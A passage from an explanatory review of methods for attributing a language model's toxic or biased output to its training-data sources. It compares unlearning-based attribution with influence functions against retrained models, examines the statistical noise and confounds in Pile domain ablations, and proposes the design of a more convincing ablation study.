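- GradCos divides out the lengths of the gradients, so that a few examples with very large gradients do not dominate.
- TracIn adds up the products at several checkpoints saved during training.
- Influence functions insert the inverse of a matrix $H$ between the two gradients. The matrix describes how the training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse shrinks the step where the loss curves steeply.

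For a model with 125 million parameters, $H$ would have about 16 quadrillion entries, so researchers approximate its inverse. Isonuma and Titov tried two approximations, Arnoldi and LISSA. They point out that GradDot, GradCos and influence functions all correspond to a single step of unlearning, and that UnTrac also performed poorly after one step.

### The test against retraining

Isonuma and Titov measured true influences by training OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model, on eight sources and then again once without each source. The sources were BookCorpus (a collection of novels), Project Gutenberg, story-like web pages, news, Hacker News, OpenWebText2, Wikipedia and Pile-CC, the Pile's selection from Common Crawl. They did this for both mixtures described earlier, one with equal-sized sources and one with unequal-sized sources.

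The test texts were toxic statements from ToxiGen, stereotyped sentences from WinoBias, and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. For each source, the researchers unlearned 10,000 randomly chosen sequences, about a thirty-second of the text in a full training run. This took about four hours on one graphics processor, compared with half an hour to unlearn a test set with the reversed version, not counting evaluation.

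The table shows the correlation between estimated and true influence. A value of 1 would mean that the estimates were exactly proportional to the true values, apart from a constant shift.

| Method | ToxiGen, equal sizes | WinoBias, equal sizes | TruthfulQA, equal sizes | ToxiGen, unequal sizes | WinoBias, unequal sizes | TruthfulQA, unequal sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
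| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 | −0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| GradDot | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 | −0.25 | 0.45 | −0.52 |
| GradCos | −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.45 | −0.34 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Influence function (Arnoldi) | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.34 | 0.58 | −0.36 |
| Influence function (LISSA) | −0.04 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

On ToxiGen, Pile-CC and BookCorpus had the most true influence. Isonuma and Titov report that both versions of UnTrac detected this and the other methods did not. But the reversed version may have ranked the remaining sources badly. In the test with equal-sized sources, its correlation with true influence fell from 0.37 to 0.12 when the researchers compared only the rankings. That was below TracIn's 0.34, while UnTrac's stayed at 0.42.

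Isonuma and Titov acknowledge that eight sources are too few for a statistically significant result. If the sources were a random sample, a correlation of 0.42 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.40 to 0.87. They split ToxiGen into 13 parts and averaged the correlations, which makes the result depend less on particular sentences but adds no sources. Their published margins of error are much narrower because they cover only the choice of the 10,000 sequences.

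They also chose UnTrac's settings by looking at its results on ToxiGen, so the ToxiGen figures probably overstate somewhat how well it works. The settings matter a great deal. UnTrac reached 0.42 with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, but −0.15 with plain gradient ascent, close to GradDot's −0.12. The researchers used the same learning rate for both optimisers, and a rate that suits Adam may be so small for plain ascent that the model hardly changes. A developer with no retrained models for comparison would have no obvious way to tell which result to trust.

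### Why the WinoBias correlations are higher

When the sources were equal in size, nearly every method did better on WinoBias than on ToxiGen, even though the sources' true influences on WinoBias barely differed. Isonuma and Titov attribute this to the older methods giving every source a similar estimate, which is close to the truth on WinoBias.

That would explain small errors but not high correlations. Correlation ignores scale, so true influences of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 correlate perfectly with estimates of 1, 2 and 3. The methods must have put the sources in roughly the right order. With eight independent points, a single correlation above about 0.71 passes the usual significance test, and both versions of UnTrac passed it here. But the table contains 42 correlations, so a few high ones could arise by chance.

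Even a correct ranking of sources would be of limited use if the differences in their influence were tiny. Removing the source with the most influence on WinoBias would then change the model's predictions about as much as removing any other.

The advantage of unlearning also disappeared on WinoBias when the sources had different sizes. The Arnoldi influence function had the highest correlation, 0.58. The rank correlation was 0.27 for UnTrac and 0.25 for its reversed version, compared with 0.45 to 0.51 for GradDot, GradCos and Arnoldi.

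One possible reason is that UnTrac unlearned 10,000 sequences of every source, however much the model had trained on. Suppose that the effects of different texts add together. Let $w_k$ be source $k$'s share of the training data, $a_k$ its effect per sequence, and $\bar{a}_{-k}$ the average effect of the text that replaces it. The true influence under a fixed training budget is then

$$w_k\,(a_k - \bar{a}_{-k})$$

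When sources have equal shares of the training data, a source's true influence rises linearly with $a_k$, so an accurate estimate of $a_k$ would correlate perfectly with it. The correlation can be weaker when shares are unequal. For example, if a web crawl has a 30% share and each of its sequences has one unit more effect than its replacement, the crawl's influence is 0.3. A source with a 5% share and a three-unit advantage has an influence of only 0.15, but it would look more important if a researcher unlearned the same amount of data from each. Scaling each estimate by the source's share might help, though Isonuma and Titov do not report trying it.

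### Predicting toxic text and writing it

The Pile ablation also pointed to books and web crawl, which is encouraging. But the OPT experiment measured only how well the model predicted ToxiGen's statements, not how much toxic text it wrote or how well it detected toxicity.

Those statements are mostly fluent English without slurs. A source that teaches a model everyday grammar will make them more probable, along with millions of harmless sentences. This may be part of the reason novels and web pages ranked highest. The model could lose some of that general fluency without writing toxic text less often, because that frequency depends on how probable toxic continuations are relative to all others.

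A researcher could correct for fluency by also estimating the source's influence on ToxiGen's benign statements and subtracting it. If removing a source raised the loss by 0.2 per token on both toxic and benign statements, the difference would be zero, giving no sign that the source favoured toxic text in particular. A difference of 0.1 would mean that removing the source reduced the probability of toxic statements more than that of benign ones. WinoBias needs the same correction, with sentences that contradict the stereotype as the comparison.

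Influence can also be estimated by starting from the model's own output. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) does this for image generators. It unlearns a generated image, much as the reversed version of UnTrac unlearns a test set, and looks for the training images that the model needed to produce it. The researchers checked the method by retraining without the top-ranked images. For language models, the equivalent would be to sample toxic continuations and use them as the test set.

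The seemingly simpler method of counting the unlearned model's toxic continuations can be misleading, because gradient ascent lowers the probability of everything in the source, including ordinary English. A model that has begun to produce broken sentences may get low toxicity scores for that reason alone.

### Unlearning in a larger model

In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) tried to limit this damage with GRACE, a method that alternates between unlearning a source and retraining on other text. Unlearning pauses whenever the model gets worse at predicting a sample of other text, and resumes once its performance on that sample has recovered. They applied GRACE to Llama-2-7B for 48 datasets, including books, Wikipedia, web pages and code.

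To decide when to stop unlearning, GRACE cuts the source's text into short pieces, shuffles them, and measures the original model's perplexity on the result. It stops when the partly unlearned model's perplexity on the intact text reaches that level.

This probably removes too much. A model that had never seen Wikipedia's mathematics articles would still know English and some mathematics from other sources, so it should predict an intact article better than a jumble of fragments. When Zhao and colleagues unlearned those articles, perplexity on them rose from 5.6 to 28.1. It also nearly doubled on physics articles, from 5.5 to 10.6, and rose by 12% on history, which the researchers describe as unaffected. Some of the rise on physics articles may be a real consequence of forgetting mathematics, but only retraining could show how much.

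Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B scored better on safety tests after it had unlearned code. They suggest that code makes a model's answers cruder because it lacks emotional content. In the Pile ablation, removing code and mathematics hardly changed toxic generation. The two studies used different models and measures, so they do not strictly contradict each other. The unlearning procedure, which ordinary models do not go through, could also have changed the model's answers in other ways. Zhao and colleagues left training a model from scratch to later work.

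They also did not know exactly what Llama-2 had trained on. They used RedPajama, a public imitation of the original Llama's training data, so some of the text they unlearned may never have been in Llama-2's corpus.

### Adding up the influence of single examples

Most estimators score individual training examples, and a researcher can add or average the scores to estimate a whole source's influence. This method is inaccurate when the examples overlap. Removing one of two nearly identical documents changes little, so both get low scores, but removing both may have a large effect. Estimates for sources are especially prone to this error because the documents in a source resemble one another.

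Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for it. Let $f$ be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on toxic sentences, and $N$ the number of training examples. For a group $S$, let $u_S$ be the sum of its members' estimated effects on the parameters, before division by $N$. Their estimate is

$$\hat{I}(S) = \frac{1}{N} \nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^\top H_f\, u_S$$

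The first term is the sum of the individual influences. The second uses $H_f$, the curvature of $f$, to account for interactions between the examples. If a group doubles in size and all its members push the model in the same direction, the first term doubles but the second quadruples.

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with real retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, using groups of examples chosen to be similar. The correction gave the best ranking in all six and raised the rank correlation by up to 0.67. TracIn did about as well as the uncorrected sum. However, the models were small and only did classification or regression. Heo and colleagues also used the correction to choose fine-tuning data for an eight-billion-parameter language model, which improved its performance on most tasks. That experiment did not test whether the correction could predict the effect of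 removing a source.

UnTrac handles overlap by recomputing the gradient after every step, so by the time it reaches a source's later documents, the model has already partly forgotten the earlier ones. This may be one reason it did better than the single-step methods on ToxiGen.

When influence scores are averaged over a source, higher averages can even go with less useful data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) averaged scores over the documents in each source and found a negative rank correlation with the measured usefulness of the data in several domains. The paper describes these experiments as preliminary and very small, and they measured usefulness, not harmful behaviour.

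Estimates from methods like TracIn also depend on when in training they are computed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applied a TracIn-style score to Pythia at different stages of pretraining, grouping text by subject. Early on, the examples that most helped the model predict text on a subject came disproportionately from that subject, most clearly for science. Later, they were less concentrated in that subject. Researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computation, but the resulting estimate could miss much of what text on a subject contributed.

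### Toxicity and refusal in fine-tuning data

Recent work on harmful behaviour has focused more on individual fine-tuning examples than on pretraining sources. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and tested whether attribution methods could find them. A method scores 1 if it ranks every unsafe example above every harmless one, and a random ranking scores about 0.01 or less.

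With Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient-based method LESS scored 0.63, while comparing the model's activations, without gradients, scored 0.99. Adding safe refusals of toxic requests to the harmless data lowered LESS to 0.37 and the activation comparison to 0.59, while WildGuard, a classifier that reads the text, went from 0.83 to 0.82. The attribution methods mistook many refusals for unsafe examples because the two look alike.

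This kind of error could make the estimate of a source's influence badly wrong. Maini and colleagues' refusal dialogues contain harmful requests, and adding them to the pretraining data made models comply with such requests less often. A method that reacts to the requests but not the replies could rank the dialogues among the most harmful sources in the corpus.

Jiao and colleagues also retrained a model without the 30 examples that LESS rated most toxic, and report that this made it safer. Attribution can therefore help identify some bad examples to remove, even if it isn't accurate for every example.

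For refusal, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how each fine-tuning example changes a simple rule fitted to a model's refusals. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tests influential examples by deleting them, giving them more weight, or rewriting them to show more of the behaviour or its opposite, and then retraining the model. Rewriting could also help test whole sources, because it changes the assistant's responses but keeps the subject of the conversation, while deletion removes both.

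## How reliable are attributions to domains?

Isonuma and Titov used retrained models as the standard for judging their estimates, but retraining also measures a source's influence with error. Two models trained on the same text can differ by chance, other text takes the place of the removed text, and the classifier that scores the output makes mistakes. In the Pile ablation by Longpre and colleagues, which supplies most of the evidence about domains and toxic output, several of these errors could be as large as the domains' apparent effects.

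### How much could be chance?

Longpre and colleagues trained only one model on each corpus, so they could not measure how much the results would change if they retrained the same model. But they reported two sets of results for unfiltered C4, one as the baseline for the toxicity filters and one as the baseline for the quality filters, and the differences between them give some idea. On prompts that mention gender, race or religion, 3.9% of continuations were toxic in one set and 3.4% in the other.

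The table compares this gap with the four largest domain effects. Its first row shows the second C4 result as though it came from an ablation. All figures are percentage changes.

| Comparison | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | Prompts that mention a group | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered C4, second result against first | −0.6 | 0.0 | −12.8 | −4.5 |
| Pile without Books | −1.7 | −4.2 | −13.0 | −6.2 |
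| Pile without OpenWeb | −1.0 | −7.3 | −6.5 | −5.2 |
| Pile without Wikipedia | +0.1 | +8.8 | +4.3 | +4.2 |
| Pile without Common Crawl | −1.2 | +1.8 | −6.5 | −2.1 |

The two C4 results are both for the complete corpus, but their composite scores differ by 4.5%, which is more than the effect of removing Wikipedia or Common Crawl from the Pile. On prompts that mention a group, the gap is almost exactly as large as the effect of removing Books. The choice of baseline also changes the estimated effect of filtering. Longpre and colleagues report that quality filters raised toxic generation by 7% to 11%, but the increases are only about 3% to 6% when the same models are compared with the other C4 baseline.

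The paper does not explain the gap between the two baselines, or state whether it comes from two trained models or from two evaluations of one. If it comes from two evaluations, variation between training runs would be additional. The baselines are also far apart on Social Bias Frames, where the model trained with the most lenient filter in each series scored close to its own baseline (90.7 against 91.2 in the toxicity series, and 93.1 for both in the quality series). This suggests that the two series differed in procedure, perhaps in the fine-tuning, and if so the gap overstates the variation due to chance. A change in Perspective API cannot explain the difference on Social Bias Frames, because that test does not use it.

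The Pile models give another estimate of the variation due to chance. Academic, PubMed, Legal, and Code and mathematics contain little conversation or abuse. If removing any of them therefore has no real effect on toxic output, the four composite changes (−1.2, −0.2, +0.8 and +0.6) are due to chance alone. Their standard deviation is 0.9. The C4 gap implies a standard deviation of about 3.2 for a single run, but that estimate is very unreliable because it uses only one pair of results.

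The typical difference between two identical runs is about 1.3% on the optimistic figure, and the effects of Books, OpenWeb and Wikipedia are all at least three times as large. The difference is 4.5% on the pessimistic figure, and even the effect of Books is only 1.4 times as large. Common Crawl's effect could easily be due to chance on either figure. The optimistic figure may be too low if all the models started from the same random parameters, because that would make them more alike than independent runs.

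Results for harmless prompts look the most dependable. The four models without a technical domain gave toxic continuations to a narrow range of 46.1% to 46.5% of these prompts. The models without OpenWeb (42.1%) and without Wikipedia (49.4%) are far outside that range, and the model without Books (43.5%) is clearly below it. This comparison also avoids the full model, whose result appears as both 45.4% and 44.4%. But it ranks OpenWeb above Books as a source of toxic output, while the composite ranks Books higher, mostly because of the noisy test on prompts that mention a group.

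For detection, the two C4 results differ by 2.1%, 0.1%, 1.8% and 0.8% on the four tests. If these differences are independent errors, the average of four tests would typically be off by about 0.7%. Removing Books, OpenWeb or Common Crawl lowered the average by 1.3% to 1.9%, and each removal lowered all four scores. These losses are therefore probably real, but the ranking of the three domains is uncertain.

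Variation of this size is normal for models this small. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on 25 corpora, three times each with different random seeds. For some corpora, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs was as high as two percentage points on most of the question-answering tests.

### How large is each domain?

Longpre and colleagues list the sizes of the domains twice, first as shares of the training data and then in gigabytes, and the two lists don't match. Books is 6.9% of the data in the first list, but 118 of 825 gigabytes, or 14.3%, in the second. Wikipedia is 2.1% in the first and 0.7% in the second, Social is 1.2% and 4.0%, and Academic is 12.9% and 7.3%. The researchers removed duplicate text before training, which could change the shares, but they don't say whether that is the reason.

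The total effect of removing a domain does not depend on which domain sizes are correct, but the effect per page does. Based on the first list, Books has a larger effect per percentage point of the corpus than OpenWeb (0.9% against 0.75%), but based on the sizes in gigabytes, OpenWeb has a larger effect than Books (0.68% against 0.43%). So it is unclear whether a page from Books or OpenWeb contributes more to toxic output.

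### What takes the place of the removed text

Longpre and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed, so dropping one domain gives the others more weight, which can change the sign of an effect. Suppose a corpus is 50% web pages, 40% encyclopaedia and 10% fiction, and a model's rate of toxic output is the weighted average of a rate for each source: 3% for web pages, 0% for the encyclopaedia and 20% for fiction. Dropping the web pages raises the model's rate from 3.5% to 4%, even though they contribute some of the toxic output, because fiction's share of the training doubles to 20%.

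| Corpus | Web pages | Encyclopaedia | Fiction | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% | 40% | 10% | 3.5% |
| No web pages, the rest scaled up | 0% | 80% | 20% | 4.0% |
| No web pages, more encyclopaedia | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.0% |

The ablation suggests that web pages make the model less toxic in the second row and more toxic in the third. Both results are correct, because web pages are cleaner than the mixture that replaces them in the second row and less clean than the encyclopaedia in the third. A claim that a domain "increases toxicity" is incomplete unless the researcher states what the domain is being compared with.

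In the Pile, this problem is worse when the removed domain is larger. Removing Common Crawl increases every other domain's share by 37%, removing Code and mathematics increases it by 24%, and removing Wikipedia increases it by only 2%.

The averaging assumption is crude, but it gives a useful limit. Write $B$ for the full model's toxic output, $w_k$ for the share of domain $k$ and $a_k$ for its own rate. The model trained without it then has

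$$B_{-k} = \frac{B - w_k\,a_k}{1 - w_k}$$

Under simple averaging, removing a domain can raise toxic output by at most $w_k/(1-w_k)$, even if the domain is perfectly clean ($a_k = 0$). For Wikipedia, with a share of 2.1%, this limit is also 2.1% after rounding. The measured increase was 4.2%, and on harmless prompts it was 8.8%. Either chance contributed a good deal, or Wikipedia's neutral tone carries over to other text, an effect that simple averaging leaves out.

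The same assumption allows a check on the full model's score. A domain can be more toxic than average only if others are less toxic, so the nine effects should sum to zero once each is multiplied by the share of the corpus left after that domain was removed. With the published composites, they add up to about −7.6. The full model is used in all nine comparisons, so an error in its score shifts every effect in the same direction. A score about 1% too high would by itself explain the discrepancy. An error of that size is well within the range of chance estimated above, but it is half the apparent effect of Common Crawl.

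### Sources that can stand in for each other

Ablating one domain at a time can also miss a source's influence. Suppose a corpus contains a forum and a collection of news comments, and either is enough to teach a model to write insults. Removing only one of them changes nothing, because the model still learns from the other, so a researcher who tried each in turn would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

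The opposite can happen too. The model may need the forum to learn the insults and the comments to learn when people use them. The table gives invented rates of toxic generation for both cases, with the rest of the corpus always present.

| Sources included | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Forum only | 30% | 10% |
| Comments only | 30% | 10% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

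If either source alone is enough to produce the toxic output, removing only one has no effect, but removing both lowers toxic generation by 20 points. If both sources are needed, removing either one lowers it by 20 points, and adding the two effects would wrongly give a total of 40.

Game theory offers a way to divide a joint effect among several contributors, called the Shapley value. It adds the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each source makes when it arrives. For a set $N$ of $n$ sources, if $B(S)$ is the behaviour of a model trained on the subset $S$ and the rest of the corpus, the value of source $k$ is

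$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[B(S \cup \{k\}) - B(S)\bigr]$$

If either source alone is enough to produce the full effect, adding the forum before the comments contributes 20 points, and adding it after them contributes nothing. The forum and the comments therefore each have a Shapley value of 10 points. These values add up to the full effect of 20 points, unlike the effects of removing each source separately.

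But if both sources are needed, the Shapley values are the same. The forum then contributes nothing when it is added first and 20 points when it is added second, which again averages 10. The difference matters to a developer because removing one source solves the problem only if both are needed. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each combination of sources as well as the averages.

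Longpre and colleagues found probable signs of redundancy between domains in their question-answering tests. Removing the Academic domain raised performance on academic questions by 2.2%, whereas removing Common Crawl lowered it by 5.9%. Their explanation is that Common Crawl, OpenWeb and Books cover so many subjects that a good deal of academic material remains without the Academic domain. PubMed was harder to replace, as removing it lowered performance on biomedical questions by 5.8%, more than removing any other domain did.

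Toxic text may be redundant in the same way. OpenWeb consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to, and such pages may well be in Common Crawl too. Removing both datasets could reduce toxic output by more than their separate effects suggest, but the experiment didn't test this.

Calculating Shapley values for all nine domains would require 512 combinations. Books, OpenWeb and Common Crawl alone would require only eight, and the study already covers four of them: the full corpus and the three single removals. The remaining four are three models that each lack a different pair of these domains and one that lacks all three. Replacing the removed data would complicate the model that lacks all three, because they make up about 41% of the data and the share of every other domain would grow by more than two thirds.

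### When the toxicity score is wrong

A domain ablation does not need a classifier to choose what to remove, so it avoids one source of error in content filtering. It still needs a classifier to score the model's output, and one that mistakes a dialect for abuse can make a harmless source look toxic.

For example, suppose that 3% of a model's continuations are really toxic and that the classifier catches them all. It also wrongly flags 20% of harmless continuations in one dialect and 2% of other harmless continuations. If the model writes a tenth of its continuations in the dialect, its measured toxicity is

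$$0.03 + 0.97\,(0.1 \times 0.20 + 0.9 \times 0.02) \approx 6.7\%$$

A researcher now removes a forum where people write in this dialect, and the new model uses the dialect in only 2% of continuations. Measured toxicity falls to 5.3%, a relative drop of about a fifth, even though the model writes exactly as much toxic text as before. That is three times the effect of removing Books from the Pile. The error rates are invented, but the example shows that when the same classifier scores both models, a stable error cancels out only if both are equally likely to write the kinds of text it misclassifies. Changing a model's sources can easily change that likelihood.

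Names of social groups could cause the same problem. Perspective gives high toxicity scores to some harmless sentences about gay people. If a prompt mentions a group, a model that repeats the group's name more often might therefore score as more toxic without being more hostile.

Content filters are more prone to this error when Perspective is used both to select the text to remove and to score the model's output, because a filter can appear to reduce toxicity when it has only made the model less likely to use the dialect. Human ratings of a sample of continuations would reveal the error if the raters know the dialect and the sample includes enough of it from both models.

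### A classifier that changes

Perspective's scores for the same text also change over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, more than two years after its release (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Gehman and colleagues had selected 25,000 full sentences from the most toxic quarter of the scale, and only 5,228 still scored that high.

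The changes were large enough to reorder models. HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time, kept each model's scores from when it was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations of its 37 models, the share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. The largest change was for OpenAI's text-curie-001, whose share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, moving it from 35th place to 23rd. HELM had been running for only about six months at the time.

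That is a relative fall of 16% with no change in the text, compared with 6.2% for the largest domain effect in the Pile. If a researcher scored the full model before such an update and the ablated model after it, the update could change the result more than removing the domain did. Longpre and colleagues cite this problem and say that they did most of their filtering and scoring within a short period, which makes the problem less likely in their experiment.

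Scoring all the models on the same day prevents this mistake, but the result may still depend on which day it was. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of several methods for reducing toxicity. Expected maximum toxicity for one of them, UDDIA, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of its publication. Most methods' scores fell roughly in proportion, but compared with the other methods, UDDIA now looked more toxic than before and DAPT looked less toxic. A change in the classifier can therefore alter the measured difference between two models as well as their absolute scores.

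Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' continuations with the date of scoring, and to rescore earlier work before comparing it with their own. Once Perspective API closes, researchers will not be able to rescore with the original tool. Teams without access already cannot begin such a study with it, because Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February 2026. A replication will need another classifier, and its results will be comparable with the original ones only if that classifier also scores the original continuations.

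A classifier with published, fixed weights would not change over time, but it could still share Perspective's errors, particularly if its developers trained it on similar comments. Using two classifiers with different training data would be safer.

### Do small ablations predict larger models?

The best recent evidence on this concerns general ability. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from four million to one billion parameters, on each of their 25 corpora. They then asked how often a small model would lead a developer to the right choice between two corpora. Let $s_A$ be the small model's score for corpus $A$ and $t_A$ the average score at one billion parameters. The decision accuracy is then

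$$\frac{\text{number of pairs with } (s_A - s_B)(t_A - t_B) > 0}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

The corpus that was better for models of 150 million parameters was also better for the large models about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Extrapolating a curve fitted to results from several small sizes was no more accurate for the same amount of computation, in any of the eight versions tested.

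If toxicity behaved the same way, a small model would put about seven of the 36 pairs in a nine-domain experiment in the wrong order. The mistakes would probably not be spread evenly, because Magnusson and colleagues found that predictions were better when runs varied little and the corpora's scores were far apart. The contrast between Books and Wikipedia is therefore much more likely to hold in a larger model than the order of Books and OpenWeb, which differ by one point.

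Predictability also varied greatly between tests. The easier set of ARC science questions gave good predictions with a hundred-thousandth of the computation that some other tests needed, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gave almost none. Using the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy improved predictions on several tests at small sizes. For toxicity, the equivalent might be to average the scores of all continuations instead of counting the prompts with at least one score above 0.5. Nobody has shown where toxic generation falls on this range, because the study measured only standard benchmarks.

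The difference in size between the models tested and much larger ones is a further problem. Magnusson and colleagues used 100 training tokens per parameter at every size, so going from 150 million to one billion parameters multiplies the training computation by about 44. Going from the 1.5 billion parameters of the Pile experiment to 100 billion, at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, would multiply it by more than 4,000.

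The effects of data can grow with model size or shrink with the amount of earlier training. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned and tested them on text from various years. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, performance fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining data and the test data, even after fine-tuning on more recent text. For models with 20 million parameters, the fall was less than 0.1 points and mostly indistinguishable from zero, so a researcher who had trained only the small models would have missed the effect. In the refusal experiments by Lu and colleagues, the protection from a fixed amount of safety text almost vanished as the amount of earlier training grew.

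The ranking may also change when a developer turns the base model into an assistant. Li and colleagues' model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean one before treatment and less toxic after it. An attribution that is correct for the base model can therefore have the wrong sign for the assistant. No published domain ablation has applied the same post-training to each ablated model and then measured toxic output again, so it is not known whether removing a given domain of the Pile would make an assistant more or less toxic.

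### Designing a convincing domain ablation

A convincing experiment would start by training the full-corpus model several times, because the number of runs needed for everything else depends on how much those models differ. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the domain has a real effect of size $\Delta$, an experiment needs roughly

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

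runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. With the pessimistic estimate for the Pile, 3.2%, that means about four runs with Books and four without, nine of each for Wikipedia and 36 of each for Common Crawl. With the optimistic estimate, 0.9%, three of each would be enough even for Common Crawl. The formula is slightly too generous when $n$ is this small, so five runs would be a sensible minimum for Books.

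The table lists corpora that would test the effect of Books against the main alternatives. All models train on the same number of tokens.

| Text removed | Replacement | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | How much identical runs differ |
| Books | More of the other eight domains | The effect as Longpre and colleagues measured it |
| Books | New text from one outside source, such as an encyclopaedia | Whether the effect depends on the replacement |
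| Books with high toxicity scores | Milder books | Whether toxic passages matter apart from fiction in general |
| Books, OpenWeb and Common Crawl | More of the other six domains | Whether these domains can stand in for each other |

The fourth row applies the idea behind the BabyLM study's matched deletion to a whole domain. It keeps the amount of fiction constant, so a fall in toxic output could not come from losing dialogue and first-person narrators altogether. The milder books should match the removed ones in length, date and genre as closely as possible, or the comparison will not separate the effect of toxicity from the effects of those differences.

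Five runs for each corpus would produce 25 models, slightly fewer than Longpre and colleagues trained for their whole study, but would cover only one domain. Testing all eight combinations would require another five corpora. The researchers could train fewer models by stopping early if the first comparison showed no effect.

Testing costs much less than training, so there is little reason to limit it. Every model should continue the same prompts. These should not come from a source in the corpus, because that gave OpenWeb an advantage on RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers should choose the main measure before seeing the results and report each test separately. Two fixed classifiers and a panel of human raters should score the output. The researchers should also measure detection and ordinary language ability, because a model can seem less toxic just because it writes poorly. Publishing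 the continuations would let others rescore them later.

The researchers could test whether the result extends further by comparing models trained on the full corpus with models trained on the corpus without Books at two or three model sizes, both before and after giving every model the same post-training. If the effect kept the same sign and roughly the same magnitude in every comparison, a developer of a larger model would have some reason to expect it too.

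Magnusson and colleagues have released models trained on the full Dolma corpus and on a version without Reddit, at all 14 sizes in DataDecide. At one billion parameters, all three training runs on each corpus are complete, but at smaller sizes the second and third stop a quarter of the way through. Without pretraining anything, a researcher could sample continuations from these models and measure how removing Reddit affects toxic output, how much the effect varies between runs and how it changes with model size.
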